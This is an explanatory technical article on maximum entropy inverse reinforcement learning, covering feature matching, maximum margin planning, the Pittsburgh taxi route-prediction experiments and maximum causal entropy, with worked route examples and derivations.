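# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the planner as a black box

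## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and why many goals fit

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a taxi driver, a robot or a computer program. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version that assumes the agent favours good courses of action exponentially more than bad ones. To predict behaviour under this assumption, a computer needs a planner, which is a procedure that takes a goal and a model of the world and returns behaviour.

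Suppose a driver can get home from work through the side streets (4 miles, six turns), by a middle route (6 miles, four turns) or on the ring road (8 miles, two turns). One evening she takes the ring road. She may dislike turning, enjoy driving and want it to last, or buy her petrol out there. She may also not care how she gets home, in which case the ring road is as good as any other route. The drive fits all of these goals, and watching her take the ring road on a hundred more evenings would not show which one she has.

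*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the usual reason for inferring an expert's goals rather than copying her actions. Its example is a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot learns that the expert likes fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that nobody showed it. If it learns only to turn right at a certain junction, it doesn't know what to do at junctions the expert never visited.

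Gammelli and colleagues also warn that goals are hard to write by hand, and that an optimising system can exploit a badly written goal in ways its designer never wanted. Inferring the goal from people's behaviour is one possible way to build AI systems that pursue what people want, but the accuracy of the inference limits how well this can work.

### The forward problem and its inverse

Most of this literature describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines by five parts. The first two are a set of states (for the driver, where she is on the road network) and a set of actions (which road to take next). The third is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and action. "Markov" refers to this property. The fourth is a reward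 function, which scores states or actions and represents what the agent wants. The fifth is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a path, a sequence of states and actions (many papers say "trajectory"). A demonstration is a recorded path of the agent whose goal is in question. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

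V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E means the average over everything chance might do.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies the reward function and the computer looks for the policy with the highest value. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as inferring the reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the learner has a set of demonstrations and the whole decision process except the reward, and must find the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

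A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Every term in the sum above is then zero, so every policy has a value of zero and every policy is optimal. With this reward, the driver on the ring road is behaving optimally, and she still would be if she drove in circles. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that such degenerate rewards can explain the observations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the underlying problem to Russell in 1998. They add that even perfect information about optimal behaviour would not solve it. For agents who choose with some randomness, they work out exactly which rewards lead to the same policy.

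Excluding the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the driver's behaviour. If her reward function penalises each mile and each turn, the ring road is her best route home whenever the penalty for a turn is larger than the penalty for a mile. She would take the same route whether a turn was as bad as 1.01 miles or a thousand.

### Matching features instead of finding the goal

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) sought a policy that performs about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without learning what that reward is. This is a weaker goal than recovering the true reward.

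Their argument needs one assumption. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, which are measured quantities such as miles, turns or collisions. Write φ for the list of features and w for the unknown weights, so that R = w · φ. The weights are the same on every path, so they can come outside the average in the formula for value, and what remains is

V = w · μ

where μ is the list of feature expectations: the (discounted) total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value, whatever w may be. If the match is only approximate, so that the distance between the learner's μ and the expert's is at most ε, then the values differ by at most the length of w times ε. Abbeel and Ng cap the size of the weights at 1, and the gap in performance is then at most ε.

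Suppose that over ten evenings the driver takes the ring road five times, the middle route four times and the side streets once, averaging 6.8 miles and 3.2 turns. If each mile carries a penalty of 1 and each turn a penalty of 2, her average penalty is 13.2 per evening. Any other driver who averages 6.8 miles and 3.2 turns has the same average penalty, and the two would still tie if the penalties for miles and turns were different.

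But many people could have that average. One might take the ring road on seven evenings out of ten and the side streets on the other three, while another takes the middle route on six and the ring road on four. The probability of taking the middle route tomorrow is zero for the first person and 60 percent for the second, but feature matching cannot distinguish between them. Ziebart and colleagues raised this objection to Abbeel and Ng's method: each policy can be optimal for many rewards, many policies give the same feature counts, and when the demonstrator behaves imperfectly, the learner needs a mixture of policies, and many mixtures fit.

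This ambiguity hardly matters for imitation, so long as the features cover what the driver cares about. If she likes a bakery on the middle route and nobody listed bakeries as a feature, the mixtures differ in value to her. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in value stays in proportion to the largest piece of reward that the features miss. Prediction, however, fails under this ambiguity even with a perfect list of features.

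### The planner as a subroutine

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats a loop. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A reinforcement learning solver computes the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds that policy to the collection and measures its feature expectations. The loop stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The proven limit on the number of rounds depends on the number of features, ε and the discount factor, but not on the number of states.

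The loop does not depend on how the solver works. Abbeel and Ng used an exact solver in their experiments on a 128-by-128 grid. In a driving simulator, they solved a coarser, discretised version of the problem without changing the loop. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method reproduced the character of all five. It learned a collision weight of −0.0767 from careful driving and +0.2340 from driving that aimed to hit other cars.

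The fifth style shows the risk of inferring goals from such weights. The driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into the ones in front. The learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.0094, which would suggest that the driver mildly liked crashing, when in fact it was indifferent to collisions. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular weights.

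*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) builds its method around the planner even more explicitly. Mobile robots of the time already had good route planners, such as A*, a search algorithm that finds the lowest-cost path across a map, but engineers had no good way to set the costs and tuned them by hand. Maximum margin planning learns the costs from example paths. It looks for weights that give each example path a lower cost than every alternative by a margin. The margin is wider for alternatives that differ more from the example.

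Each update takes one call to the planner. Say the current guess is that a mile costs the driver 1 and a turn costs 0.5. The planner returns the side streets, at a total of 7, but she took the ring road, with 4 more miles and 4 fewer turns. So the learner makes miles cheaper and turns dearer, each in proportion to the difference. With a step of 0.1 the prices become 0.6 and 0.9, the ring road now costs 6.6 against 7.8 for the side streets, and the planner returns the ring road. (The real algorithm also adds a bonus to places the demonstrator avoided before it plans, which is how the margin gets in, and a term that keeps the weights small.)

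The only thing the learner needs from the planner is the features of the path it returns. It doesn't need to look inside the planner to find out how the chosen route changes with the weights. A fixed route's total penalty is the sum of its miles and turns, each multiplied by its weight, so the penalty's rate of change with the weight on turns is the number of turns. The same holds for the route with the lowest penalty, because it can be treated as fixed while the weights change slightly. Where two routes tie, either one gives a usable direction, which mathematicians call a subgradient.

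Ratliff and colleagues tried this with A* on satellite images. The system learned to follow roads in a region it had not seen from a single example path along a road, and it learned to stay among trees from a different single path drawn under cover. They also compared it, on laser scan data, with a classifier trained to predict the next step. The classifier typically got 70 to 85 percent of steps right but still produced poor routes, which suggests that long routes need to be planned as a whole.

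The method can use almost any planner, with some restrictions. A* works only if every cost is positive, so the learner has to keep its weights within bounds that ensure this. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an online summary by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, describes the method as suitable for any planner that minimises a cost over paths, and names A*, Dijkstra's algorithm and solvers for Markov decision processes (MDPs). In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that this predecessor of the maximum entropy model needs "only oracle access to an MDP solver", meaning that it can query the solver without seeing how it works. The idea of the planner as a black box is thus older than the maximum entropy model.

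Ziebart and colleagues objected to the margin because sometimes no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They thought this happened often, since people are imperfect and planners leave things out. The driver's middle route is an example. Its miles and turns are exactly halfway between those of the other two routes, so its reward is too, whatever the weights on miles and turns. It can therefore never beat both routes, and at best ties with them, when a turn counts the same as a mile. A method that requires a clear winner cannot properly explain an evening when the driver takes the middle route.

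### Choosing the least committed model

Ziebart and colleagues went back to feature matching and added a rule for choosing among the matches. The rule uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

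In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution, such as its averages, should choose the highest-entropy distribution consistent with those facts. Any other choice would assume a regularity that the facts do not support. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should put the chance of heads at one half.

The driver's trips average 6.8 miles and 3.2 turns. The mixture of ring road and side streets has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the mixture of middle route and ring road has 0.97. Each gives one of her routes zero probability, which the averages don't require. The highest entropy the averages allow is 1.41 bits, reached only by a distribution of 55.4 percent for the ring road, 29.2 percent for the middle route and 15.4 percent for the side streets. Each route is about 0.53 times as likely as the one before, the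 exponential pattern that gives the taxi model its form. These probabilities differ somewhat from her actual frequencies of 50, 40 and 10 percent because the model uses only her averages.

A weakness of Jaynes's principle is that its results depend on what someone chooses to count as one outcome. With no data, each of three routes gets a probability of one third. If the map lists the ring road twice, once for each of two lanes, there are four entries with a probability of one quarter each. The ring road's total probability rises from a third to a half, even though no one has learned anything about the driver.

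### What a black box can return

Black-box access to a planner means that the learner can send it a reward function and read what comes back, without seeing its workings or differentiating through them (calculating how a small change in the input passes through every internal step to the output). What comes back depends on the planner:

- **A best path, or only its cost.** A* returns the cheapest route across a map. Maximum margin planning needs the path, so that it can count the features along it.
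- **Sampled paths.** The planner produces example runs of the behaviour it has computed, and the learner averages their features. Abbeel and Ng allow for feature expectations estimated in this way.
- **Action probabilities.** For each state the planner gives the chance of every action, such as a 30 percent chance of a left turn at some junction. Ziebart and colleagues compute these, and from them how often the agent should visit each state.
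- **Values.** The planner gives the expected total reward from each state, or after each action in it. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest value.

A maximum entropy model can't be fitted from the best route alone, because the learner needs averages over all the routes the driver might take, each weighted by its probability. For any given weights on miles and turns, a planner that returns only the best route will return either the route with 8 miles and two turns or the one with 4 miles and six turns, choosing arbitrarily if they tie. Neither route matches an average of 6.8 miles and 3.2 turns.

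## Learning taxi drivers' preferences in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum entropy model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS loggers in the cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. A program matched the readings to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips. The researchers threw out roughly 30 percent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

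In their Markov decision process, the states are over 300,000 road segments and the actions are over 900,000 transitions between them. Actions never fail, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. The researchers assumed that the reward weights are the same for every destination, so they could learn a single set of weights from all the trips. They described each path by 22 features: its miles on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and how often it goes straight, left, right, hard left or hard right.

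These drivers could not be expected to take the best route every time. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study of the same drivers, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite earlier research in which only 35 percent of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip. No route ever received more than eight votes, and four online map services recommended three different routes between them.

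### The probability of a route

Write φ(path) for the feature totals of a whole path and d for the average totals over the recorded trips. The model has to give each path a probability P(path) such that

Σ P(path) φ(path) = d

and, among all the distributions that satisfy this, it must have the highest entropy, −Σ P ln P. (The natural logarithm replaces the base-2 one here, which only changes the unit.)

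The usual tool for such problems is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which puts a price on breaking each constraint. With a list of prices w, one for each feature, and another price λ for the rule that probabilities sum to 1, the quantity to maximise is

−Σ P ln P + w · (Σ P φ − d) + λ (Σ P − 1)

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to the probability of every path is zero:

−ln P(path) − 1 + w · φ(path) + λ = 0

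Solving for P(path) gives exp(w · φ(path)) multiplied by exp(λ − 1), which is the same for all paths. The probabilities sum to 1 only if this common factor equals 1/Z, where Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(w · φ(path)) over all paths. So

P(path) = exp(w · φ(path)) / Z(w)

The Lagrange multipliers w are the reward weights, and w · φ(path) is the reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Ziebart and colleagues derived this exponential preference by matching the averages and assuming nothing else, without a theory of how taxi drivers think. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that taxi drivers really choose this way.

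### Fitting the weights

To find w, Ziebart and colleagues look for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. Taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging over the trips gives the log-likelihood

L(w) = w · d − ln Z(w)

(Trips with different endpoints each have their own Z, and the learner averages over those too.) The derivative of the first term is d. For the second term, the chain rule gives

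∇ ln Z = (1/Z) Σ φ(path) exp(w · φ(path)) = Σ P(path) φ(path) = μ(w)

where μ(w) is the list of feature expectations under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇L = d − μ(w)

or the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. If the model makes more left turns than the drivers did, the learner lowers the weight on left turns. L has no false peaks, so this climb works from any starting point, and at the top the two sets of counts agree.

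Suppose there are two routes to the station, one with a single turn and one with three, and drivers take the first on 80 percent of trips. They average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 turns. With a weight of zero on turns, the model assigns half the trips to each route, an average of 2.0 turns. The gradient is 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6, so the weight should decrease. Adding half the gradient changes it to −0.3. The model then assigns 65 percent of trips to the one-turn route, so its average falls to 1.71 turns and the gradient is −0.31.

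The optimization ends when the one-turn route is four times as likely as the three-turn route. That requires exp(−2w) = 4, so w = −ln(4)/2, about −0.69. At this weight, each extra turn halves a route's probability.

If every driver had taken the one-turn route, the weight would have kept falling indefinitely, because no finite weight makes the other route's probability zero. A penalty on large weights prevents this. In the companion study, Ziebart and colleagues use such a penalty mainly to keep highly specialised features from fitting the training trips perfectly.

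### Why the planner can stay closed

The learner computes d once, from the GPS records. In each round, it sends w to the planner, gets back μ(w) and subtracts it from d to get the gradient. It never has to work out how the planner's output would change with the weights, because the gradient has already been derived by hand and depends only on d and μ(w), an average that the planner can compute.

This depends on the measure of fit. If the learner instead matched features by minimising the squared distance between d and μ(w), the gradient would contain the derivative of μ(w). To compute that derivative, the learner would have to differentiate through the planner, query it many more times, or obtain further statistics from it, such as how the features vary together across paths.

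There is another way to see why the log-likelihood is so convenient. The logarithm of the partition function is the best achievable value in a planning problem:

ln Z(w) = max over P of [ w · Σ P φ + H(P) ]

where H is the entropy. The problem on the right is to choose probabilities for the routes so as to collect as much reward as possible, with a bonus for unpredictability. Researchers call this entropy-regularised planning, and its solution is the maximum entropy model.

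The two routes to the station show how the trade-off works at the fitted weight of −0.69. Always taking the one-turn route gives a reward of −0.69 and no bonus. Choosing by coin toss gives an average reward of −1.39 and a bonus of 0.69, for the same total of −0.69. The 80/20 split gives an average reward of −0.97 and a bonus of 0.50, for a total of −0.47, the highest of any split. At this weight Z is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and its logarithm is also −0.47.

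The envelope theorem, a standard result in optimisation, applies here. When w changes slightly, the best plan also changes, but at a maximum a small shift in the plan has no first-order effect on the total. To first order, the total changes only through the direct effect of w on the reward, which is μ(w). For instance, lowering the weight on turns from 0 to −0.01 lowers ln Z from 0.6931 to 0.6732, a rate of about 2.0, which is the average number of turns at weight zero.

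Maximum margin planning relies on the same fact, but when two routes tie, they give two different counts. The entropy bonus removes this problem by giving both routes some probability.

The theorem holds only if the planner solves the problem with the bonus included. A*, for instance, leaves it out. A planner that stops early or approximates may return an average that is not the derivative of ln Z. The learner can't detect this error, because it stops when the returned average equals d, whether or not that average is correct.

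### Adding up the routes

The formula for Z sums over every path, and there are far too many to enumerate. On a street grid, 184,756 shortest routes lead to a corner ten blocks east and ten blocks north, and about 138 billion lead to a corner twenty blocks each way. The algorithm can avoid enumerating them because routes share their endings.

The backward pass starts at the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all the ways of completing the trip from state s. At the destination it is 1. Everywhere else, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, set out, it obeys a recursion:

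Z(s) = Σ over actions a of exp(reward of a) × Z(next state)

The computer applies this rule across the map for a fixed number of rounds, which covers routes up to that length. It then knows how much of the total at each junction comes through each road, and that share is the probability of taking the road:

P(a | s) = exp(reward of a) × Z(next state) / Z(s)

The forward pass places a driver at the start with probability 1 and moves this probability along the roads, splitting it at every junction in those proportions. Adding up the probabilities for each road gives the expected number of times the driver uses it. Multiplying these numbers by the features of the roads gives μ(w).

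Multiplying the junction probabilities along a route recovers the path model. Each Z(next state) in a numerator cancels the Z(s) in the following denominator, leaving the exponentiated reward of the route divided by Z at the start. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, uses this cancellation to connect the model with recursive logit, which transport researchers developed separately. In recursive logit, a traveller chooses one road at a time while weighing everything that comes after it. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), the 2008 method repeats its updates until they converge, while recursive logit solves a system of linear equations. The learner can use either method as its planner.

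Loops can make the sum infinite even when every road has a positive cost. Suppose a driver at a junction can circle either of two blocks and return, at a cost of 0.5 per lap. Each extra lap multiplies a path's term in the sum by exp(−0.5), about 0.61, but doubles the number of possible paths, so together those paths contribute about 1.21 times as much as the paths with one lap fewer. The sum is finite only if a lap costs more than ln 2, about 0.69. The planner therefore fails at some weights, just as A* can fail without positive costs.

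### Three routes from A to B

Before 2008, some researchers had modelled noisy choices one junction at a time. In their action-based model, which Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also used, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the reward of the best route that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues compare this with their own model on a small map where three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and then fork, while route 3 leaves A on its own road.

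Suppose each route has a total reward of −2, and the shared road has a reward of −1. The backward pass gives Z = 1 at B and 2 × exp(−1), or 0.74, at the fork. At A, route 3 contributes exp(−2) = 0.14 and the shared road contributes exp(−1) × 0.74 = 0.27. The driver therefore takes the shared road on two trips out of three and chooses each branch at the fork equally often, so each route gets a third of the trips.

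The action-based model compares only the best route down each road. Both of these routes are worth −2, so route 3 gets a probability of 50 percent, and routes 1 and 2 get 25 percent each. On the return trip from B, the driver meets the junctions in a different order and the probabilities change, although the routes are the same.

This distortion is called label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as sentences. The action-based model divides probability among the options at each junction, so a route through many forks receives less. This can even make a worse route the most likely one. If routes 1 and 2 improve to −1.5 and route 3 stays at −2, the model gives route 3 about 38 percent and the better routes about 31 percent each.

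Equal shares aren't always the better prediction, though. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in the last hundred yards, a driver may well think of them as one route, and a split of 50, 25 and 25 percent would then match her choices better. The path model gives the shared road a double share for the same reason that listing the ring road twice raised its probability.

The action-based model is also harder to fit. Ziebart and colleagues note that its likelihood can have several peaks, so a learner may get stuck on a lower one. An action's score depends on the best route after it, and which route is best can change with the weights.

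### Results on the test trips

For the Pittsburgh experiment, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of every path up to some length. This made training much faster and excluded most loops. They then gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its predicted route with the real one.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
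|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model scored best on every measure, and the researchers report that its lead was statistically significant. However, it only narrowly beat the action-based model. An ordinary lowest-cost search using the action-based model's weights came within about one percentage point of the best distance score. Label bias evidently did little harm when the task was to predict a single route.

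It did more harm to the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 1.06 in average log probability means that the maximum entropy model typically gave a driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the other model did. Maximum margin planning and the travel-time model have no entry in that column because they don't produce probabilities.

Predicting a single route requires a simpler planner than training does. The most likely route is the one with the highest reward, so once the weights are known, an ordinary shortest-path search can find it, provided that no road has a negative cost.

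The companion study trained on 80 percent of the trips instead of 20, and it added features for the time of day, traffic reports and individual road segments. In that study, Ziebart and colleagues matched 82.6 percent of the distance, compared with 72.5 percent for travel time. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell which change produced the improvement.

The same study illustrates why it helps to learn preferences instead of habits. The task was to predict 55,725 decisions at junctions, given the driver's destination. A simple frequency model based its predictions on what drivers had done at the same junction when heading for the same part of the map. It was right 85.8 percent of the time when the whole map counted as one destination, but only 59.3 percent when the researchers divided the map into four million cells. More precise destinations made it less accurate because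 the data included hardly any trips through the same junction to the same cell. The maximum entropy model, which planned a route to the exact destination, was right 91.0 percent of the time, and 93.2 percent with the time of day and traffic reports added.

### Guessing where a driver is going

A model that gives probabilities to routes can also work backwards from half a route to its destination. Suppose that a driver has gone from A to B. Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability in the light of evidence, gives

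P(destination | A to B) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The ratio is large when the drive so far has brought the driver closer to a destination, in terms of the learned costs, and small when it has led away from it. Here the learner needs the partition function itself from the planner, where training needed only feature averages. In one example with five possible destinations, a driver heading west had taken a very inefficient way to reach any of the three in the east. The model divided nearly all the probability between the other two, mostly according to how popular each had been in the past.

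The companion study covered a harder version of the task, predicting destinations for 1,881 trips without a short list of candidates. It mainly compared the maximum entropy model with Predestination, a system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz that assumes drivers want to save time and learns how efficiently they do so. After 10 percent of a trip, the maximum entropy model's prediction was 6.70 km from the true destination on average, against 7.74 km for the best version of Predestination. Predestination was slightly closer after 60 percent (4.46 km against 4.70), and the maximum entropy model was closer again after 90 percent (3.32 km against 3.69).

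These guesses for the maximum entropy model are averages over all destinations with nonzero probability. Using the single most likely destination instead raised the error after 10 percent of a trip to 11.18 km.

### A later check of the algorithm

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm doesn't always compute the averages that the path model calls for. Ziebart confirmed to them that it is approximate. Their proof uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then predicts equal visits to all states, whatever the reward, while the path model favours paths through rewarding states. (The path model's own answer is odd as well, since an agent with no influence can't steer towards anything.)

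*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact version of the two passes and compares it with the 2008 algorithm on taxi data from Porto, Portugal, with 14 road features and about 293,000 road segments. The median share of distance matched was 64.3 percent for the exact algorithm and 50.5 percent for the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm matched 31.4 percent, little better than the 27.1 percent for random weights. Its predicted routes differed from the real ones by a median of 178 km in their feature totals. No trip in the data was longer than 29 km, so many of those routes must have been far longer than any real trip.

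Snoswell and colleagues blame the approximate gradients. Their proof doesn't fully explain the Porto result, because it relies on random outcomes, and a turn in Porto always leads to the same road. The backward pass's starting values may be part of the reason. The version printed in 2008 sets Z to 1 at every state, so its sums include drives that stop anywhere when the rounds run out. The version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* sets Z to 1 at the destination and to 0 elsewhere, which leaves only completed trips. In Pittsburgh, the restriction to reasonably good paths would have excluded most of the wandering drives, which may be why the original experiment did so much better than the one in Porto.

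## Modelling an agent whose actions can fail

The taxi model assumes that actions never fail. Many agents have less control than that over what happens next: a robot's wheels slip, and a helicopter drifts in the wind. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues covered such cases with an approximation. They multiplied the exponentiated reward of each path by the probability of every chance event along it:

P(path) ≈ exp(w · φ(path)) × Π P(next state | state, action) / Z

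where Π means the product over all steps. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 0 or a gamble that gives +2 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so an agent who cares about average reward has no reason to prefer either. Under the approximation, the safe path has a weight of exp(0) = 1, the winning path 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69, and the losing path 0.5 × exp(−2) = 0.07. The gamble therefore gets 3.76 of the total weight of 4.76, or 79 percent. The approximation also implies that the agent wins 98 percent of its gambles, when the true chance of winning is 50 percent.

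This optimism would distort the inferred goal. If a real agent gambled half the time, the learner could reproduce that only by adding a penalty of about 1.32 for gambling, even though the agent doesn't mind gambling.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with higher stakes. An agent can take a long, safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the approximation gives the shortcut a probability of one third, and with strong enough discounting it favours the shortcut. Making the bad outcome worse than −100 would change almost nothing, because the path to it already has a weight close to zero.

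### Choosing before the coin lands

The formula approximates a more exact model that usually takes too much computation to use. That model draws a result for every possible action in advance, treats the world as certain given those results, and averages over many draws. In the gamble, the agent then bets 88 percent of the time when the coin is going to land well and 12 percent of the time when it isn't. The average is 50 percent, which looks right, but the agent wins 88 percent of its bets because its choice depends on the result of a toss that hasn't happened yet.

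Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy the model maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty about each action, given only what had happened by the time the agent chose it:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the double bar marks the restriction to the past and present. The model's policy is the one with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature averages. Chance events keep their real probabilities.

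Keeping the coin fair would not have been enough if the model still maximised the entropy of whole paths. Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy is the sum of the causal entropy and the entropy of the state transitions, so an agent can raise it by seeking out random events. Suppose the gamble pays nothing either way. Path entropy is highest when the three paths (safe, heads and tails) are equally likely, so the agent gambles two times out of three. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra term "bonus entropy". Causal entropy excludes this term, so an agent that maximises it gambles half the time.

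### The soft Bellman equations

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the form of the policy, as it did for the taxi model, and the multipliers again serve as reward weights. The result is a pair of equations that a computer solves backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(next state) | s, a ]

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions available in s, and V is zero once the episode is over. The policy is

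ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing under the same policy, with a bonus for unpredictable choices later. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action. The equations relating Q and V are the soft Bellman equations. Replacing the logarithm of the sum of exponentials with a maximum turns them into the ordinary Bellman equations, which planners use to compute optimal behaviour.

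The equations take a plain average over the possible outcomes of an action and a soft maximum over the agent's possible actions. In the gamble, the average of +2 and −2 is 0, so both actions have Q = 0. Then V = ln 2 = 0.69, and each action has probability exp(0 − 0.69), or one half. The older model also applied the soft maximum to outcomes, after adding the logarithm of each outcome's probability. Ziebart and colleagues describe this as an agent "paying" a penalty to ignore the randomness. In the gamble, the penalty for winning is ln 2, so a prize of 2 is still worth 1.31. In Gleave and Toyer's shortcut example, the causal model averages 1 and −100 to get −49.5, so the agent almost never takes the shortcut.

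When outcomes are certain, the average has only one term, so V(s) is the logarithm of the taxi model's Z(s) and the two models agree. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues tried to correct the approximation with a recursion that put the average over outcomes inside the exponential. Their printed formula averages Z where the 2010 version averages ln Z. Without the logarithm, the recursion doesn't reduce to the taxi model when outcomes are certain, so the omission was probably a slip.

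The causal model predicts a 50 percent chance of choosing the gamble, whether the stakes are 2 or 2,000. A person who is wary of large losses would choose it less often at the higher stakes. The learner can represent that only through the reward, for instance by making a loss of 2,000 count for more than a gain of 2,000.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend these equations to very large populations whose members care about their long-run average reward. Discounting normally ensures that repeated updates converge on a single answer. Average reward has no discounting, so the researchers restore convergence by altering the transition probabilities.

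### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy minimises a forecaster's worst-case average log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the action the agent took. In the worst case, an opponent chooses the agent's behaviour from all those with the required feature averages, and the forecaster must predict each action from what has already happened.

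In the gamble, average winnings are zero however often the agent bets, so the average doesn't show how often it bets. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance that the agent gambles has a loss of 0.69 whatever the agent does. A forecaster who gives a 79 percent chance has a loss of 0.24 if the agent always gambles, but 1.56 if it always plays safe.

The guarantee assumes that the forecaster knows the transition probabilities and the agent's true feature averages. It covers the worst case, so another model may predict a particular agent better. It also doesn't establish whether the inferred reward is correct.

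To compare the two models, Ziebart and colleagues simulated three agents chasing and avoiding one another on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. The models learned from five runs of 40 steps and then predicted the actions in a sixth. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently assigned higher probability to the agents' actual actions than the older model did.

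They also tried the method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect attempts at hovering. A controller using costs from maximum margin planning hovered badly because no cost function made the demonstrated flights optimal. A controller using the causal model's costs hovered better than the demonstrator.

### Separating choices from luck

The learner still fits the weights by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the weights. Substituting Q − V for ln π, and then the definition of Q, gives

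ln P(actions) = Σ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ) ]

If outcomes were certain, each expected value would cancel against the V of the following step. Only the total reward minus V(s₀) would remain, which is the log-likelihood of the taxi model. With random outcomes, every step leaves a remainder:

E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ₊₁)

This is the value the agent could expect minus the value it got, or in other words its bad luck. Luck averages out to zero over enough demonstrations, provided that the assumed transition probabilities are right. What remains is

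L(w) = w · d − V(s₀)

The derivative of V(s₀) with respect to the weights is μ(w), the feature expectations of the policy. The gradient is therefore d − μ(w), the demonstrated features minus the expected features, as it was for the taxi drivers. The learner can again treat the planner as a black box.

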